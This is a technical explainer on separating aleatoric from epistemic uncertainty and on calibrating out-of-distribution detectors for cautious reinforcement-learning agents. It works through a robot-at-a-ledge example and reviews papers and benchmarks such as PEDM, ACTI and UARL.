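Here y is the next outcome of a particular action in a particular state, such as a fall or a safe crossing, and θ is one of the models the agent considers possible. E_θ is the average over those models, weighted by their probabilities, or a plain average over the members of an ensemble. H(y) is the entropy of the averaged prediction and represents total uncertainty. H(y | θ) is the entropy of one model's prediction, and its average over the models is the aleatoric estimate. Subtracting this average from H(y) leaves I(y; θ), the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is the epistemic estimate.

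The second decomposition uses variance:

Var(y) = E_θ[σ²(θ)] + Var_θ[μ(θ)].

Each model predicts an average outcome μ(θ) and a noise variance σ²(θ). The aleatoric estimate is the average predicted variance, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the predicted averages. Suppose one model predicts an average drift of 4 centimetres for the robot, another predicts 6, and both predict a noise variance of 9. The aleatoric estimate is 9, the epistemic estimate is 1 and the total is 10. If wind raises the predicted noise variance to 90 but the two averages stay the same, the epistemic estimate is still 1. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that this version suits numerical outcomes, because variance has no clear meaning for unordered categories.

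In *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived the entropy version by asking how much a learner should expect one more data point to reduce the entropy of its beliefs about the network's weights. The expected reduction equals I(y; θ). In a test with 750 noisy points in three clusters, their epistemic estimate was highest in the gaps between clusters, even though the noise varied across the input range. They warn that in harder problems the most informative points may lie elsewhere. They also used a similar decomposition in a safe reinforcement learning method that counts the risk that the agent's model is wrong but ignores the risk from noise.

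### What a bad sensor does to the estimate

Suppose an ensemble has two models of the ledge. One predicts a fall with probability 0 and the other with probability 0.2. Their average prediction is 0.1, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The entropies of the two separate predictions are 0 and 0.722 bits, and their average, 0.361 bits, is the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate is 0.469 minus 0.361, or 0.108 bits.

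Suppose the robot learns about falls from a tilt sensor that misreports a quarter of falls and a quarter of non-falls. The models now predict the sensor's reading. The first gives a 0.25 chance of a "fall" reading, and the second gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. The total uncertainty is now 0.881 bits and the aleatoric estimate is 0.873, which leaves an epistemic estimate of 0.009 bits, about a twelfth of the earlier figure.

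The models' predictions about falls still differ as much as before. If arriving by the ledge earns 10 points and a fall loses 90, the ledge is worth 10 under the first model and −10 under the second, with either sensor. But a filter that blocks actions with an epistemic estimate above 0.05 bits would stop the robot when it has the good sensor and let it onto the ledge when it has the bad one.

The general reason is the *data-processing inequality*. If a reading z depends on the model θ only through the actual outcome y, then I(z; θ) ≤ I(y; θ). Random errors, blur and rounding can't add information about which model is right, and they usually remove some. Stronger wind has the same effect as a worse sensor, because the robot's position in strong wind is its position in light wind plus a further random push.

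Mutual information measures how much an agent would learn from one more observation. The robot with the bad sensor would learn less from each crossing, so it would need roughly twelve times as many to make the same early progress. Mutual information is useful for choosing where to explore, because an agent shouldn't waste time on uninformative observations. A safety check needs to measure what the agent doesn't know now, and here lower mutual information means that the same ignorance will last longer.

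The inequality compares two sensors while the agent's beliefs stay fixed. In practice, noise also leaves the agent less certain, which raises mutual information. The test case from the comparison of estimators shows which effect is larger. The robot starts with a prior variance of 1 for the ledge's average cost and sees ten results with noise variance σ². If V is its posterior variance, the mutual information between the next result and the average cost is ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²).

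| After ten tries | σ² = 1 | σ² = 10 | σ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior variance V | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.007 |

The correct posterior variance rises tenfold, while mutual information falls to about a tenth. The filter set at 0.05 bits would block the ledge at the lowest noise level and allow it at the other two, where the posterior variance is higher. The robot's beliefs are already exactly Bayesian, so a better ensemble would not remove the error.

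### The same disagreement in a different place

Even without a bad sensor, the estimate depends on where the predictions lie, as it did for the ledge in calm and gusty weather. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart, just like 0 and 0.2, but they give only 0.029 bits. When the models differ by small amounts, a simple approximation shows why:

I ≈ Var(p) / (2 p̄(1 − p̄) ln 2),

where p is a model's predicted chance of a fall and p̄ is the average of those predictions. The denominator is largest at p̄ = 0.5, so the same spread counts for least near even odds. The bad sensor reduces the estimate in two ways: it halves the gap between the predictions, which cuts the variance to a quarter, and it moves the average from 0.1 to 0.3. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses the version of this expression for several outcomes as its epistemic measure, and proves that shifting all the predictions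 changes the result.

There is also a ceiling. With K possible outcomes, total entropy can't exceed log₂ K, so

epistemic estimate ≤ log₂ K − aleatoric estimate.

For two outcomes, the epistemic estimate can be at most 1 bit minus the aleatoric estimate. With the bad sensor, every prediction lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so each has an entropy of at least 0.811 bits. The epistemic estimate can therefore never exceed 0.189 bits, even if one model is certain of a fall and the other is certain of safety. A veto set at 0.2 bits for a good sensor would never trigger with this one. At maximum noise, the limit is zero, so the epistemic estimate is also zero, as de Jong and colleagues derive.

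Before choosing a threshold, a builder should therefore calculate the highest value the estimate can reach at the expected noise level. If that maximum is below the threshold in some situation, the agent needs another reason to hold back there, such as a low count of real tries.

### What an epistemic measure ought to do

Wimmer and colleagues judged the entropy decomposition against six axioms, labelled A0 to A5. A0 requires that no estimate be negative. A4 requires only aleatoric and total uncertainty to rise when the agent's beliefs move towards even odds without changing shape. The table compares entropy and variance on the other four axioms, which concern the epistemic estimate.

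| Axiom for the epistemic estimate | Mutual information | Variance of predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A1: zero when the agent is sure of one model | Yes | Yes |
| A2: highest when all probabilities seem equally likely | No | No |
| A3: rises when beliefs spread out around the same average | Yes, though the paper says no | Yes |
| A5: unchanged when beliefs shift without changing shape | No | Yes |

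The failure of A2 matters for actions that nobody has tried. If the robot considers every fall rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, mutual information is 0.279 bits out of a possible 1. It reaches 1 bit only when the robot thinks that it will either always fall from the ledge or never fall, because a single crossing would then show which is true. With the bad sensor, mutual information under complete ignorance drops to 0.062 bits. This is lower than the 0.108 bits for the two models with the good sensor, where the risk was already known to be at most 0.2.

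Mutual information satisfies A3, although Wimmer and colleagues also state that it doesn't, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) repeats the claim. Wimmer and colleagues' definition of A3 requires the average prediction to stay fixed as the beliefs spread, so total entropy stays fixed too. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, spreading the beliefs lowers the average entropy of the individual models. Mutual information is total entropy minus that average, so it must rise. Their example doesn't meet the definition, because it moves from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform range from 0 to 1, which changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5. Even so, mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. The objections based on A2 and A5 are unaffected.

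The aleatoric half of the decomposition is also flawed, because it can count ignorance as noise. The agent can't observe the true noise, so it averages the noise predicted by models it isn't sure of. If the robot has uniform beliefs about an untried ledge, the aleatoric estimate is 0.72 bits, although the robot has no evidence of any noise. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of two datasets, from 1% to 100%. More data should leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, but the estimate started high and fell in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, because it had initially included some ignorance.

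The choice of estimator also affected whether uncertainty was labeled aleatoric or epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. A square is ambiguous however much training data the classifier has, so the aleatoric estimate should rise. It rose with a deep ensemble. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, most of the increase appeared in the epistemic estimate and the aleatoric one stayed almost unchanged. An auditor therefore can't reuse one estimator's threshold for another, even when both use the same formula.

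### Small ensembles and large networks

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a finite ensemble can't produce every combination of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. With N members and C outcomes, the epistemic estimate can't exceed log(min(C, N)), so for a pair of networks it is at most 1 bit. The possible values are restricted further when the members are confident. If all five members of an ensemble are completely certain, the aleatoric estimate is zero and the averaged chance of a fall must be a multiple of one fifth, so the epistemic estimate can only be 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits.

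When members disagree less sharply, at least one must give a probability between 0 and 1, and its entropy counts as noise. Suppose four members put the chance of a fall at 0 and the fifth puts it at 10%. The total uncertainty is 0.141 bits, of which the formula assigns 0.094 to noise and only 0.048 to ignorance. If the fifth member's estimate drops to 1%, the share assigned to ignorance falls from 34% to 22%. When a danger is rare, perhaps only one member has learned anything from a near miss, and the formula counts most of the disagreement as noise.

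Christensen and colleagues describe the unreachable combinations as an infeasible region, which lies entirely where the aleatoric estimate is at most log(2)/N, with N the number of ensemble members. This limit is 0.2 bits for five members and 0.1 bits for ten, so adding members shrinks the region. They proved the shape of the region's boundary for two outcomes, such as falling and not falling. For more outcomes, the shape remains a conjecture supported by simulations.

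They compared this geometry with trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used four sizes of one network design, from about 4 million to 41 million parameters, with either ensembles or dropout. They left three of the ten classes out of training and tested how well each estimate identified images from those classes. As the networks grew, both estimates fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to roughly 20% in the largest. Researchers call this shrinkage *epistemic collapse*. The epistemic estimate is meant to detect unfamiliar images, but the aleatoric estimate often detected them better.

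Part of the explanation is that larger networks make more confident predictions, which cluster in the corner where the geometry forces the aleatoric estimate above the epistemic one. Christensen and colleagues say this isn't the only cause, and cite a proposal that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so the predictions of separately trained copies differ less.

The larger networks were also more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images. The estimate can therefore still be useful for ranking inputs after it collapses, but a fixed threshold or penalty becomes unsafe. Replacing a small network with a large one while keeping the old threshold will make the agent less cautious, even if the data haven't changed.

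The expected estimate also rises with the number of ensemble members, N, even if the underlying beliefs are the same. A small ensemble's average prediction lies too close to its own members, so the formula underestimates disagreement. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with a *jackknife*, which recalculates the total with each member left out in turn and extrapolates from the difference. The correction is weakest for very confident predictions and small ensembles. The simplest precaution is to use the same number of members when comparing calm and noisy conditions.

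### Subtracting the noise from the error

Some agents don't use an ensemble. They measure how wrong a prediction was, estimate how much of the error was noise, and treat the rest as ignorance. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, built *aleatoric mapping agents* on this principle. One network predicts both the next state and the variance of each of its parts. The agent's curiosity reward is

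‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η · (sum of the predicted variances),

where s′ is the next state, μ̂ is the prediction and η sets how much noise to subtract. When the agent watches static, the squared error stays high, but so does the predicted variance, and the reward shrinks towards zero.

The method works well against the noisy television. In a simulated set of rooms, one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. An ensemble also handled the noise, but random network distillation did badly, even though its target never changes for a given input. In the video games *Super Mario* and *Space Invaders*, where the extra action showed random photographs, both the ensemble and random network distillation got stuck. Mavor-Parker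 and colleagues suggest that a trap with so many different images keeps looking new.

A cautious agent depends on an accurate noise estimate. The average squared error has two parts, the true noise σ² and the square of the prediction's own mistake. Suppose the wind on the ledge has a variance of 1 and the robot's prediction is off by 3, so the squared error averages 10. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the subtraction leaves 9, which is all due to ignorance. But the network trains its noise estimate on the same errors. In one dimension, the training loss is E/s² + λ log s², where E is the average squared error, s² is the noise estimate and λ is a setting. For a fixed prediction, the loss is lowest at s² = E/λ. With λ and η both at 1, the fitted noise estimate is 10 and the subtraction leaves 0.

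An explorer can tolerate this because it collects its reward early, before the noise estimate rises to match the error. The same problem is dangerous for a robot deciding whether to step onto the ledge. If the robot's noise estimate is too high in a place it has rarely seen, subtracting that estimate hides real ignorance and makes the ledge look well understood.

The settings that keep an exploring agent from being distracted by noise make this worse. With λ = 0.1, the agent in the rooms reached 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With λ = 1, the counts were 85 and 5. A λ of 0.1 makes the network predict noise more readily, and by the formula above, the best-fitting noise estimate is then ten times the squared error. To compensate for overestimated noise in this task, Mavor-Parker and colleagues clipped the reward between 0 and 1. Clipping turns a negative result into zero,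 which an exploring agent treats as "not interesting" but a cautious agent would treat as "fully known".

They acknowledge that noise estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, and say that a partly random policy offsets misleading rewards in practice. A safety filter shouldn't depend on that offset. A builder who wants to subtract noise should estimate it separately, for example by repeating an action under fixed conditions, and should subtract nothing where there are too few repeats. The agent also needs a way to predict the error before it acts, because the formula above requires the next state.

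### Why explorers still use information gain

Mutual information can still be a good guide to exploration. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) defend it in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. They call it *expected information gain*, and an agent can calculate it from its models before acting. They prove that, under standard conditions, the gain from a new observation falls to zero as the agent's beliefs settle on the true dynamics, whereas a reward based on prediction error may not fade in a noisy place.

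They also derived how fast the reward fades for one kind of model, a Gaussian process. The rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions, and α measures how smooth the true dynamics are. With d = 4 and α = 2, halving the reward takes about 16 times as much data. The result assumes that the agent samples passively or at random, and choosing observations well may make the reward fade faster.

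The experiments used Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one version the noise was constant, and in the other it was greater at higher speeds and near the valley floor. The information gain of an ensemble fell towards zero in both, while prediction error and the entropy of the averaged prediction levelled off at higher values. With varying noise, a planner rewarded for information gain solved the task in 18 of 20 runs of under 1,000 steps, compared with 8 for a planner rewarded for entropy. With constant noise, the figures were 17 and 10.

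This is good evidence that information gain keeps an explorer away from noise. But the theorem shows only that the gain is low if the agent knows the dynamics. A safety check needs the converse, that the agent knows the dynamics if the gain is low, and the bad sensor is a counterexample. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that information-theoretic measures in general can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure and still be useful for choosing which data to collect.

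### Measure disagreement about the harm itself

Variance avoids some of these problems. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies it to categories by treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event. If p is the chance of a fall predicted by each model and p̄ is the average across models, total uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of p. Predictions of 0 and 0.2 give 0.09 = 0.08 + 0.01, and predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.25 = 0.24 + 0.01. The epistemic part is 0.01 in both cases, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that shifting every prediction by the same amount never changes it. The paper also confirms that the epistemic part fails A2, so complete ignorance still doesn't get the highest value.

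Variance doesn't solve the sensor problem by itself. If the builder calculates it from the predicted readings, 0.25 and 0.35, it falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. This is a much smaller drop than that of mutual information, but still a drop to a quarter. The solution is to calculate disagreement about falls. If the sensor misreports a known share q of outcomes, the chance of a real fall is

p = (p_reading − q) / (1 − 2q),

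which turns 0.25 and 0.35 back into 0 and 0.2. The correction also doubles any error in the predicted readings when q is a quarter, as it should, because a bad sensor does leave the robot less certain. If q is a half, the formula divides by zero, and the readings contain no information about falls.

Variance is a weak measure of disagreement about rare dangers. Predictions of 0 and 0.01 have the same variance as predictions of 0.40 and 0.41, even though only the first pair disagrees about whether a danger exists at all. Mutual information is about 67 times higher for the first pair. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces this difference to the loss behind each measure. Mutual information comes from logarithmic loss, which reacts strongly to probabilities near zero, while variance comes from squared error, which treats equal differences alike at every probability.

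A cautious agent can make small disagreements about danger easier to detect by measuring them in points of expected return. If a fall loses 900 points and a safe arrival earns 10, models that predict fall rates of 0 and 1% value the ledge at 10 and 0.9 points. The standard deviation between these values is 4.55 points, more than the 3 points the robot gains by choosing the ledge over the long route when nothing goes wrong. The builder can make this comparison directly because both quantities are in points. A noisier sensor doesn't change the disagreement as long as the models' beliefs about falls stay the same.

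For a single large network, there is an approximation that takes less computation. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate the variance of a predicted probability by the squared length of its gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when the weights change slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The method assumes that the uncertainty about every weight is equal and independent, and rescales it to 1. The result can therefore rank predictions, but its size can't be meaningfully compared with a number of points. On small synthetic problems, its rank correlation with a reference calculation that takes much more computation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

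### What counts as noise depends on the model

All these formulas assume that the agent has a fixed line between noise and ignorance. Alamri and colleagues show that the line can move even when the models stay the same. If the builder intends to use one member of an ensemble but isn't sure which, disagreement among the members is epistemic uncertainty about that choice. If the builder instead averages all the members into a single predictor, there is no choice left to make, and the same disagreement becomes part of the predictor's entropy, which people usually read as noise.

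The two models of the ledge give a total uncertainty of 0.469 bits under both readings. The first reading splits it into 0.361 bits of noise and 0.108 of ignorance, while the second counts it all as noise. Software can end up with the second reading by accident when one component averages the ensemble's predictions and passes only that average to the component that decides whether the agent should be careful. The deciding component can't recover the members' disagreement from the average, so it should receive every member's prediction.

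Their analysis also contains a term that neither estimate covers, the distance between the average prediction and the truth. With squared error, the expected loss they study is

(p̄ − p*)² + Var(p) + average of p(1 − p),

where p* is the true chance of a fall. If p* is 0.3 and the models predict 0 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.08. The models' shared mistake is four times the epistemic estimate. The agent can't calculate the first term because it doesn't know p*, and an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake will show no sign of it.

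A richer model, like the wind gauge, can turn apparent noise into something the agent can learn. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), this is true of many practical sources of uncertainty but not of radioactive decay, because physical law makes its timing random and no larger class of models could predict it. The noise from wind, slipping wheels and grainy cameras is mostly the learnable kind. The builder should therefore record what the model leaves out whenever the aleatoric estimate is high in a dangerous place.

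The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data can reduce, holds only if the data bears on what the agent doesn't know. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the outcome depends entirely on one hidden yes-or-no fact. There is no noise, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. But none of the data the agent collects in ordinary use depends on that fact, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit no matter how much data it collects. A single observation of another kind removes the uncertainty completely.

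On the hillside, the agent may not know whether the ledge has a crack underneath. It could find out by looking once from below, but not by making another million trips along the long route. If its estimate of epistemic uncertainty falls during those trips, the estimate must be wrong about the crack. When a builder lists the dangerous actions, it helps to note which observation would settle the doubt about each one and to check whether the agent has ever made it.

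## Add a detector for unfamiliar situations, and set it against the right background noise

An agent that may underestimate its own ignorance needs another signal to stop, which an *out-of-distribution detector* can provide. This program runs alongside the agent and scores how much each moment differs from records of normal operation. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the agent can stop, call a human or switch to a simpler policy.

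Builders can set the threshold without any examples of danger. They run the agent in ordinary conditions, collect the scores and choose a value that few scores exceed. If they choose the 99th percentile, one normal reading in a hundred causes a false alarm. But the detector then classes whatever the training data contained as normal, including its noise.

A detector measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not how uncertain the agent is about the return that will follow an action. If someone paints the rocks along the long route red, a detector that uses camera images may raise an alarm even though the route's value hasn't changed. On the ledge in ordinary weather, the same detector may raise no alarm even though the robot's value networks disagree widely.

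Early work on reinforcement-learning agents used one number for both purposes. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) used the uncertainty of the agent's value network as the detector's score, and found bootstrapped networks more reliable than dropout over the course of training. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested three uncertainty methods by changing the physics of simple tasks or corrupting the images, and ensembles did best. Most later detectors score observations or movements directly.

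### How noise moves the threshold

Suppose a detector uses one sensor reading, which averages 0 in normal operation and 0.5 when the ground under the robot starts to give way. Noise spreads the readings normally around either average with standard deviation σ. The 99th percentile of the normal readings is 2.326σ, so the chance that a reading taken during the danger raises an alarm is

P(Z > 2.326 − 0.5/σ),

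where Z is a standard normal variable. In quiet conditions, with σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.23 and the detector catches 99.6% of dangerous readings. In noisy conditions, with σ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.16, more than twice the average dangerous reading, and the detector catches about 9%.

| Training data | Deployment | Threshold | False alarms | Dangerous readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | 0.23 | 1% | 99.6% |
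| Noisy | Noisy | 1.16 | 1% | 9% |
| Noisy | Quiet | 1.16 | Practically none | One in 60 billion |
| Quiet | Noisy | 0.23 | 32% | 70% |
| Half quiet, half noisy | Quiet | 1.03 | Practically none | One in 15 million |
| Half quiet, half noisy | Noisy | 1.03 | 2% | 15% |

If a builder calibrates the detector in strong wind and deploys the robot in calm weather, the detector never raises an alarm, even in unfamiliar situations. Because there are no false alarms, it seems to work well in daily use. Calibrating in calm weather and deploying in strong wind is a much easier mistake to notice, because the detector raises an alarm on a third of normal readings.

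Detectors based on learned models have the same problem. PEDM (Haider et al., 2023) trains an ensemble of networks to predict a range of possible next states from the current state and action. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the detector draws samples from these predictions and scores the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample. Suppose it draws 50 samples of a single number, and the actual outcome is 0.5 away from the average prediction. If the networks have learned a noise level of 0.1, the nearest sample is typically about 0.27 away. If they have learned 0.5, it is typically about 0.02 away, so the same outcome gets a much lower score.

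### What randomised training costs and what it gains

*Domain randomisation* means training an agent in many simulated versions of its environment, with different weights, friction, lighting or sensor noise. Designers use it because no simulator matches the real world exactly. If the range of simulated conditions includes the real ones, the agent should cope with them.

As the last two rows of the table show, when half the training data is quiet and half is noisy, the noisy half almost entirely determines the threshold, and the detector stops working in quiet conditions. If the robot has learned to keep its footing on moving ground, the detector has less need to raise an alarm there. But if randomisation only made the readings more varied, and the robot never practised on ground that gives way, it has lost the alarm without getting better at handling such ground.

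Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, tried to get the benefit of randomisation without losing the detector. Their method, UARL, widens the range of conditions in steps and checks after each step whether the agent is ready:

1. Collect one dataset from the ordinary simulator and another from a slightly more varied version.
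2. Train an ensemble of *critics*, networks that estimate action values, to fit the ordinary data. On the more varied data, penalise each critic for matching its own training target.
3. Measure how much the critics disagree on a small set of recordings from the real environment.
4. If they disagree more than a threshold allows, treat the varied data as ordinary, widen the range and train again. Otherwise, deploy the agent.

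The penalty in step 2 is exp(−(Q − target)²/2δ²), where Q is the critic's estimate and δ = 0.01. It is 1 when a critic exactly matches its target and about 0.01 when the critic is off by 0.03. The penalty doesn't stop all the critics from erring in the same direction, so their disagreement still depends partly on their different starting weights.

In a simulated four-legged walker called Ant, Danesh and colleagues raised the body mass to 5 and then 10 times its normal value. The version of UARL they tested kept familiar and unfamiliar masses apart at every stage. EDAC, another ensemble method, separated them well after the first widening but rarely after the second. (The paper puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of the critics' variance in 100 familiar runs, which would flag 95% of those runs. It elsewhere describes a 95% limit, which is presumably what they used.)

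They also tested the method on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They first trained it in simulation, varying its body mass by up to 1 kg either way. On ten recordings from the real robot, the critics' variance was above the threshold, so the method ruled out deployment. After they widened the range to 3 kg and trained for another 1,000 steps, every recording passed. That range was still well below the simulator's default of 5 kg. The robot then carried a 3 kg load over concrete, carpet and terrazzo in 60-second trials without a failure.

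These trials show that the approved policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed. The threshold also changed when the range widened, so a builder who copies the method should check how much of the improvement came from lower variance and how much from the new threshold. The ten recordings came from a safe default policy, so they may contain few of the actions the new policy would choose.

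Critics can also agree about an environment that has changed. A change in the environment's parameters doesn't always change the correct action values, although Danesh and colleagues state that it must. If a robot earns one point per step whatever happens, for example, its action values are the same in any wind. More realistically, a change that affects only rare falls will barely alter the average return until the falls are frequent enough or lose enough reward. A builder who uses critics as a detector should therefore add a second detector that scores the robot's movements directly.

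### What the benchmarks caught and missed

Researchers usually compare detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In the example above, the AUROC is over 0.999 in quiet conditions and 0.76 in noisy ones. An AUROC of 0.76 may look acceptable, but the detector catches only 9% of dangerous readings in noisy conditions. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show that the builder set the threshold for the wrong noise level.

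Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, showed early on that faulty sensors are easier to detect than changed physics. They ran trained agents in seven simulated tasks and, partway through, either corrupted some readings or changed the wind, gravity or the agent's own body. Their detectors predicted the next observations and scored the error. Average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults and between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed physics. The changes that were harder to detect also did more harm. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, sensor faults lowered the score from about 214 to between 124 and 186, and changed physics lowered it to between 81 and 118. The detectors raised false alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern considered far too many for practical use.

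Noise can also change its pattern without getting stronger. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes the same error again and again. They trained agents in random noise, then made each noise value depend on an earlier one while keeping the magnitude constant. On a plain stream of such noise, PEDM had an AUROC of about 0.5, because each step looked ordinary. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps and scored 0.89 and 0.83 on two such patterns. PEDM was usually better at detecting large, sudden changes, so they suggest combining the two detectors. A follow-up, *DEEDEE* (2025), uses only two statistics and needs much less computation.

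*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in LunarLander. For each change, the table gives the AUROC of the best detector and the average number of steps before that detector raised an alarm. Each run had 334 steps left after the change, and a run without an alarm counts as 334.

| Change | Best AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled readings | 0.998–0.999 | Under 1 |
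| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine repeats an old command | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement larger than normal | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually become larger | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements larger after one action only | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM was the best detector in the last four rows, but it rarely raised an alarm in time. Its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, and most abnormal scores stayed below that. It never raised an alarm for the change that followed only one action. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps would also have flagged 88% of the normal ones.

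Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test, which compares a detector's scores after a change with those before it. Scores can rise during a normal run, so this drift can make a detector look better than it is. When they compared each step with the same step of a normal run, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The studies from 2021 and 2024 compared steps within a run, so drift may have inflated their figures.

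Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six tasks in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). On the four kinds of change that they could test in every task, their detector ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. ACTI compares how well one model predicts each step forwards with how well another predicts it backwards. A simpler version without the backward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so they recommend it.

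Two kinds of change remained hard to detect. A late reading looks ordinary on its own, so detectors that score one observation at a time had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51 on late readings in LunarLander, while PEDM reached 0.73. When the physics changed after only one action, no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm. On the same kind of change in the video game Breakout, ACTI reached about 0.89, while detectors that score single observations did worse than chance. Each of these two changes could be tested in only two of the six tasks, so the evidence is limited.

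### An unfamiliar action in a familiar place

Like the state-only estimate in the linear example, a detector that receives only observations gives the same score whatever action the robot proposes. So it raises no alarm when the robot is in a familiar spot and proposes stepping onto the ledge.

Adding the action raised ACTI's average AUROC by only 0.01. Mittag and colleagues explain that their agents nearly always took the same action in a given state, so the state already indicated the action. The benefit was larger for late readings in LunarLander, where AUROC rose from 0.52 to about 0.68.

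But these tests don't cover the robot on the ledge. In all of them, the environment or its sensors changed while a fixed policy kept making its usual choices. Nobody tested whether a detector notices when an agent chooses an untried action in a familiar place. The stuck engine doesn't test this either. The detectors received the commanded action instead of the executed one, and the best detector in July succeeded because the spacecraft drifted into unusual positions.

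Detectors such as PEDM and ACTI also need the next state, so they can raise an alarm only after the robot has stepped onto the ledge. Checking an action beforehand requires a score for the current state and the proposed action. The November study tested one such score, the distance from the average state-action pair in normal data. It ranked tenth of the 15, and adding it to ACTI didn't help. However, these tests could hardly have shown its value, because the way the policy chose actions never changed.

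Distance from an average is still a poor measure of unfamiliarity. In the earlier steering example, the robot often uses −1 and 1, which average to 0, the setting that leads onto the ledge. A detector based on this distance would give its highest familiarity rating to 0, which the robot has never tried. Counting neighbours, as in the coverage audit, avoids this mistake.

### Calibrate by noise level and over whole runs

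The simplest way to avoid using the wrong background noise is to set a separate threshold for each noise level, such as 0.23 in calm weather and 1.16 in strong wind. The robot then has to determine which one applies, preferably with an independent instrument such as a wind gauge. If it estimates the noise from the same readings it is checking, the danger can raise the threshold and go undetected. Suppose the ground starts to give way in calm weather and half of the recent readings have shifted by 0.5. Their standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.27, the threshold rises to 0.63, and the detector catches only 10% of dangerous readings instead of 99.6%.

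In strong wind, the correct threshold still misses most dangers, so the detector has to combine several readings. The average of 20 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.5/√20 ≈ 0.11. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of these averages, 0.26, the detector catches 98% of cases instead of 9% once all 20 readings come from the dangerous period. But averaging also delays detection. For ACTI, at a middling severity of change, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2, which may be too long for a robot on a ledge.

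Averaging works this well only when the noise is independent from step to step, and gusts last longer than one step. If each noise value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, as in the illustrations by Nasvytis and colleagues, the standard deviation of a 20-step average is about 0.43. The detector then raises a false alarm 27% of the time at the old threshold of 0.26, and increasing the threshold to the correct value of 0.99 leaves it catching only 12% of dangers. Builders should therefore calibrate on unbroken recordings from each noise level, because shuffling the readings removes this correlation.

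The false-alarm rate also needs to be set for whole runs. At 1% per reading, a normal run of 500 independent readings has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. In November, Mittag and colleagues allowed alarms on 5% of normal steps, and ACTI then took 11 steps on average to react to a change. That is only about nine steps faster than an alarm that goes off at random on 5% of steps, which would take about 20.

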